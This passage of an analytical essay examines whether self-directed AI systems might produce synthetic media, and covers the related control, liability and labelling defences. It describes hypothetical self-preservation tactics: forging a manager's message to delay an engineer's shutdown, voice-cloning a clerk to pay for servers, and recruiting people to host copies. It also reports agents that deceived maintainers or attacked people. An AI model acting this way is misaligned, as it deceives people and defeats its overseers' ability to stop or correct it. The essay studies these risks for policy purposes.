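A self-directed system would probably treat a fake photograph only as a means to some other goal. The usual argument for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things are useful for almost any goal. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* lists gathering resources and power, improving one's own capabilities, deceiving adversaries and preserving one's own existence.

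A system might try to keep itself running even though nobody gave it that goal. It would have no body, bank account or legal identity, so it would often need people to act for it, and synthetic media would be an easy way to get them to do so. It could call an accounts clerk in a cloned voice to get a server paid for, or write to an employee in the administrator's style to get a password. It could befriend people online who might host a copy of it. If an engineer was about to switch it off, it could forge a message from her manager telling her to wait.

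These are all familiar frauds aimed at one person or a few people. A system trying to survive would have reason to avoid a mass campaign, because it would attract investigators. If self-directed systems made synthetic media, the early cases might therefore look like ordinary scams. Such scams also avoid most of the limits that audiences place on propaganda.

Showing that deception would be useful doesn't show that it is likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue them. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks a system would have to be extraordinarily indifferent to such things to disempower humanity in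 pursuit of its goals, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish that systems will be that indifferent.

Thorstad's argument is about catastrophe, so it is less reassuring about forged messages. Many people who would never seize a country have lied to keep a job. Similarly, a self-directed system would need only a modest willingness to deceive to forge a message.

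For a self-directed system to be a likely source of synthetic media, four things would have to be true:

- It has an end that nobody assigned, and the end lasts from one task to the next.
- Money, access, allies or continued operation would help with that end.
- Its other goals and its training don't hold it back from deceiving people.
- It can deceive them well enough, and for long enough, to benefit.

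The evidence for the last two is no longer negligible. AISI's agent invented reviewers and nearly got malicious code accepted, though it did so to complete its assigned challenge and with some safeguards off. As evidence on the other side, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But what a model does is better evidence than its answer to a hypothetical question, and the agent that deceived the maintainers also came from a company that trains its models to behave well.

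Training could in principle give a system a goal that nobody assigned. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training today's agents on tasks gives them goals at several levels, including gaining capabilities that make them more successful in general. By the same logic, an agent trained on thousands of publicity campaigns might start seeking attention for its own sake. Thorstad replies that the key-collecting agent was very simple, and that a model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

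No published incident shows that the first condition has been met, which would require a system that kept pursuing the same goal under unrelated orders. Without that condition, the other three describe only an agent that serves a person badly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes a scale for loss of control in general, with six warning levels from normal operation at Level 0 to a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms at Level 5. It distinguishes documented cases from hypothetical patterns that would be worrying if observed. Self-directed deception is still one of the hypothetical patterns.

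### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the 78 election deepfakes, describe AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They think much of the worry about independent AI systems comes from a mistaken view of the technology. They expect systems to become far more capable, but they think safety depends on how much power a system has, meaning its ability to change its environment, and that people can prevent a very capable system from acquiring too much.

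Human control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think such approval usually turns into rubber-stamping or makes companies lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer methods that engineers already use in other fields, such as audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. They also expect markets to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

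"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which a system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, as a "speculative" risk. By this it means that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Its example is a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the paper argues, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The paper treats deception by AI systems as a real problem, but an engineering one that developers can work on before and after release.

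Narayanan and Kapoor take human misuse more seriously, but they doubt that the model is the right place to stop it. A model can't distinguish a shop owner's request for a persuasive email from a scammer's. The better defences are downstream of the model, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor also rank pollution of the information ecosystem among the risks that matter more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, argues that, on their view, laws written now against AGI catastrophes would address the wrong risks.

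*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within two to ten years. The group agrees that control methods are valuable while systems are near human ability, but doubts that they would work on much more capable systems. It also argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and briefly went offline. Millions of people were soon asking it questions again.

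The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. It thinks that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger didn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk of nuclear war as a different kind of uncertainty, but forecasters disagree widely about that risk too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent.

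For synthetic media, the reply about bold users is the more damaging one. The paperclip robot has to earn trust before anyone gives it an important job, but people can put a fake news page online without earning any. A propagandist may even prefer an agent that lies, which a hospital would reject. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this when they contrast transport with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and companies have arguably neglected safety. Their argument is much stronger as a reason to doubt that firms will deliberately deploy self-directed systems.

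Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's team has since found that AI beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity. That result casts doubt on the idea behind the prediction but doesn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. They were also unsure how much to allow for limited human patience, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length.

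### Intent and liability

According to *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), the July attack on Hugging Face looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. Hugging Face reported it to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it (Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, 2026). The investigation led to a company that had been running a test. If no one there wanted a break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove any charge that requires intent.

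Many offences of deception require both an act and a state of mind. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message that one knows to be false, intending to cause its likely audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm, without a reasonable excuse. The operator of the fake news page ordered false stories to frighten a town, so he would probably struggle to defend himself by saying he had never read the one about the maintenance shutdown. The owner who said only "grow this account" neither knew about the false stories nor intended to frighten anyone. If a self-directed system wrote the stories, there might be no one to convict, because a court can't convict software and no person had the required knowledge or intent.

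The same difficulty can arise in civil claims that depend on fault. ChatGPT once produced a summary for a journalist that falsely said a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters' defamation case, finding no evidence that the company had been negligent, had known the statement was false or had recklessly ignored the truth. The court also relied on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and on the journalist's disbelief. An agent that publishes an article, as Rathbun did about Shambaugh, gives readers no such warning, so another court could decide differently.

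One way around the problem is to judge people against what they should have done, rather than by what they intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for holding the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards such as reasonable care. Rathbun's operator says he didn't order the attack on Shambaugh, but he accepted the agent's combative personality file and left the agent running afterwards. A claim of carelessness would be much easier to support than a claim of malice.

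Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, including causation.

It is natural to hold the operator responsible when an agent uses bad means for an assigned goal, because the operator chose the task, the tools and the amount of supervision. If training gave a system a goal its operator never wanted, the developer was better placed to prevent it. Product liability suits that case because an injured person has to prove a defect but not a guilty mind. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not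 for a ruined reputation or a distorted election. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should prevent harm in advance by designing agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. If the training held, this design would also help when an agent adopted a harmful subgoal that nobody ordered. However, someone with an open-weight model could try to train the refusal away.

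A law can also require a remedy when no culprit has been found. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which a victim can make even if nobody knows who or what posted the image.

### Which defences need an operator

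The EU's labelling rules depend on people being willing to obey them. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to put machine-readable marks on the output, though amendments this year gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A fake news page that published AI-generated stories without human review would have to label them, but its operator would have a strong incentive not to.

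| Defence | Does it assume a human operator? | Does it work against open-weight models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account bans by model providers | No, but it needs an account that the provider can close | No, if the model runs privately |
| Prosecution and sanctions | Yes, someone whom the authorities can identify and deter | Only if investigators find the operator without a provider's records |
| Labelling duties | Yes, a provider or user willing to comply | Weakly, since a user can often remove the marks |
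| Provenance records | No, if cameras and publishers sign genuine material | Yes for signed genuine material, but not for marks on fakes |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | No, it looks at behaviour | Yes, though varied behaviour can defeat it |
| Checks by the target, such as calling back before a payment | No | Yes |

Article 50 also applies to open-source generators, but open-weight models can still escape it in practice. This gap is likely to widen as small models improve. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models running on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of different personas, although nobody has tested the models in a real coordinated campaign.

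The defences that still work don't depend on who made the fake. If the power station published signed photographs from its own cameras, residents could compare them with a picture of a fire there, whether it came from a neighbour, a foreign government or a self-directed system. This would help only if enough residents knew the signed photographs existed and looked at them.
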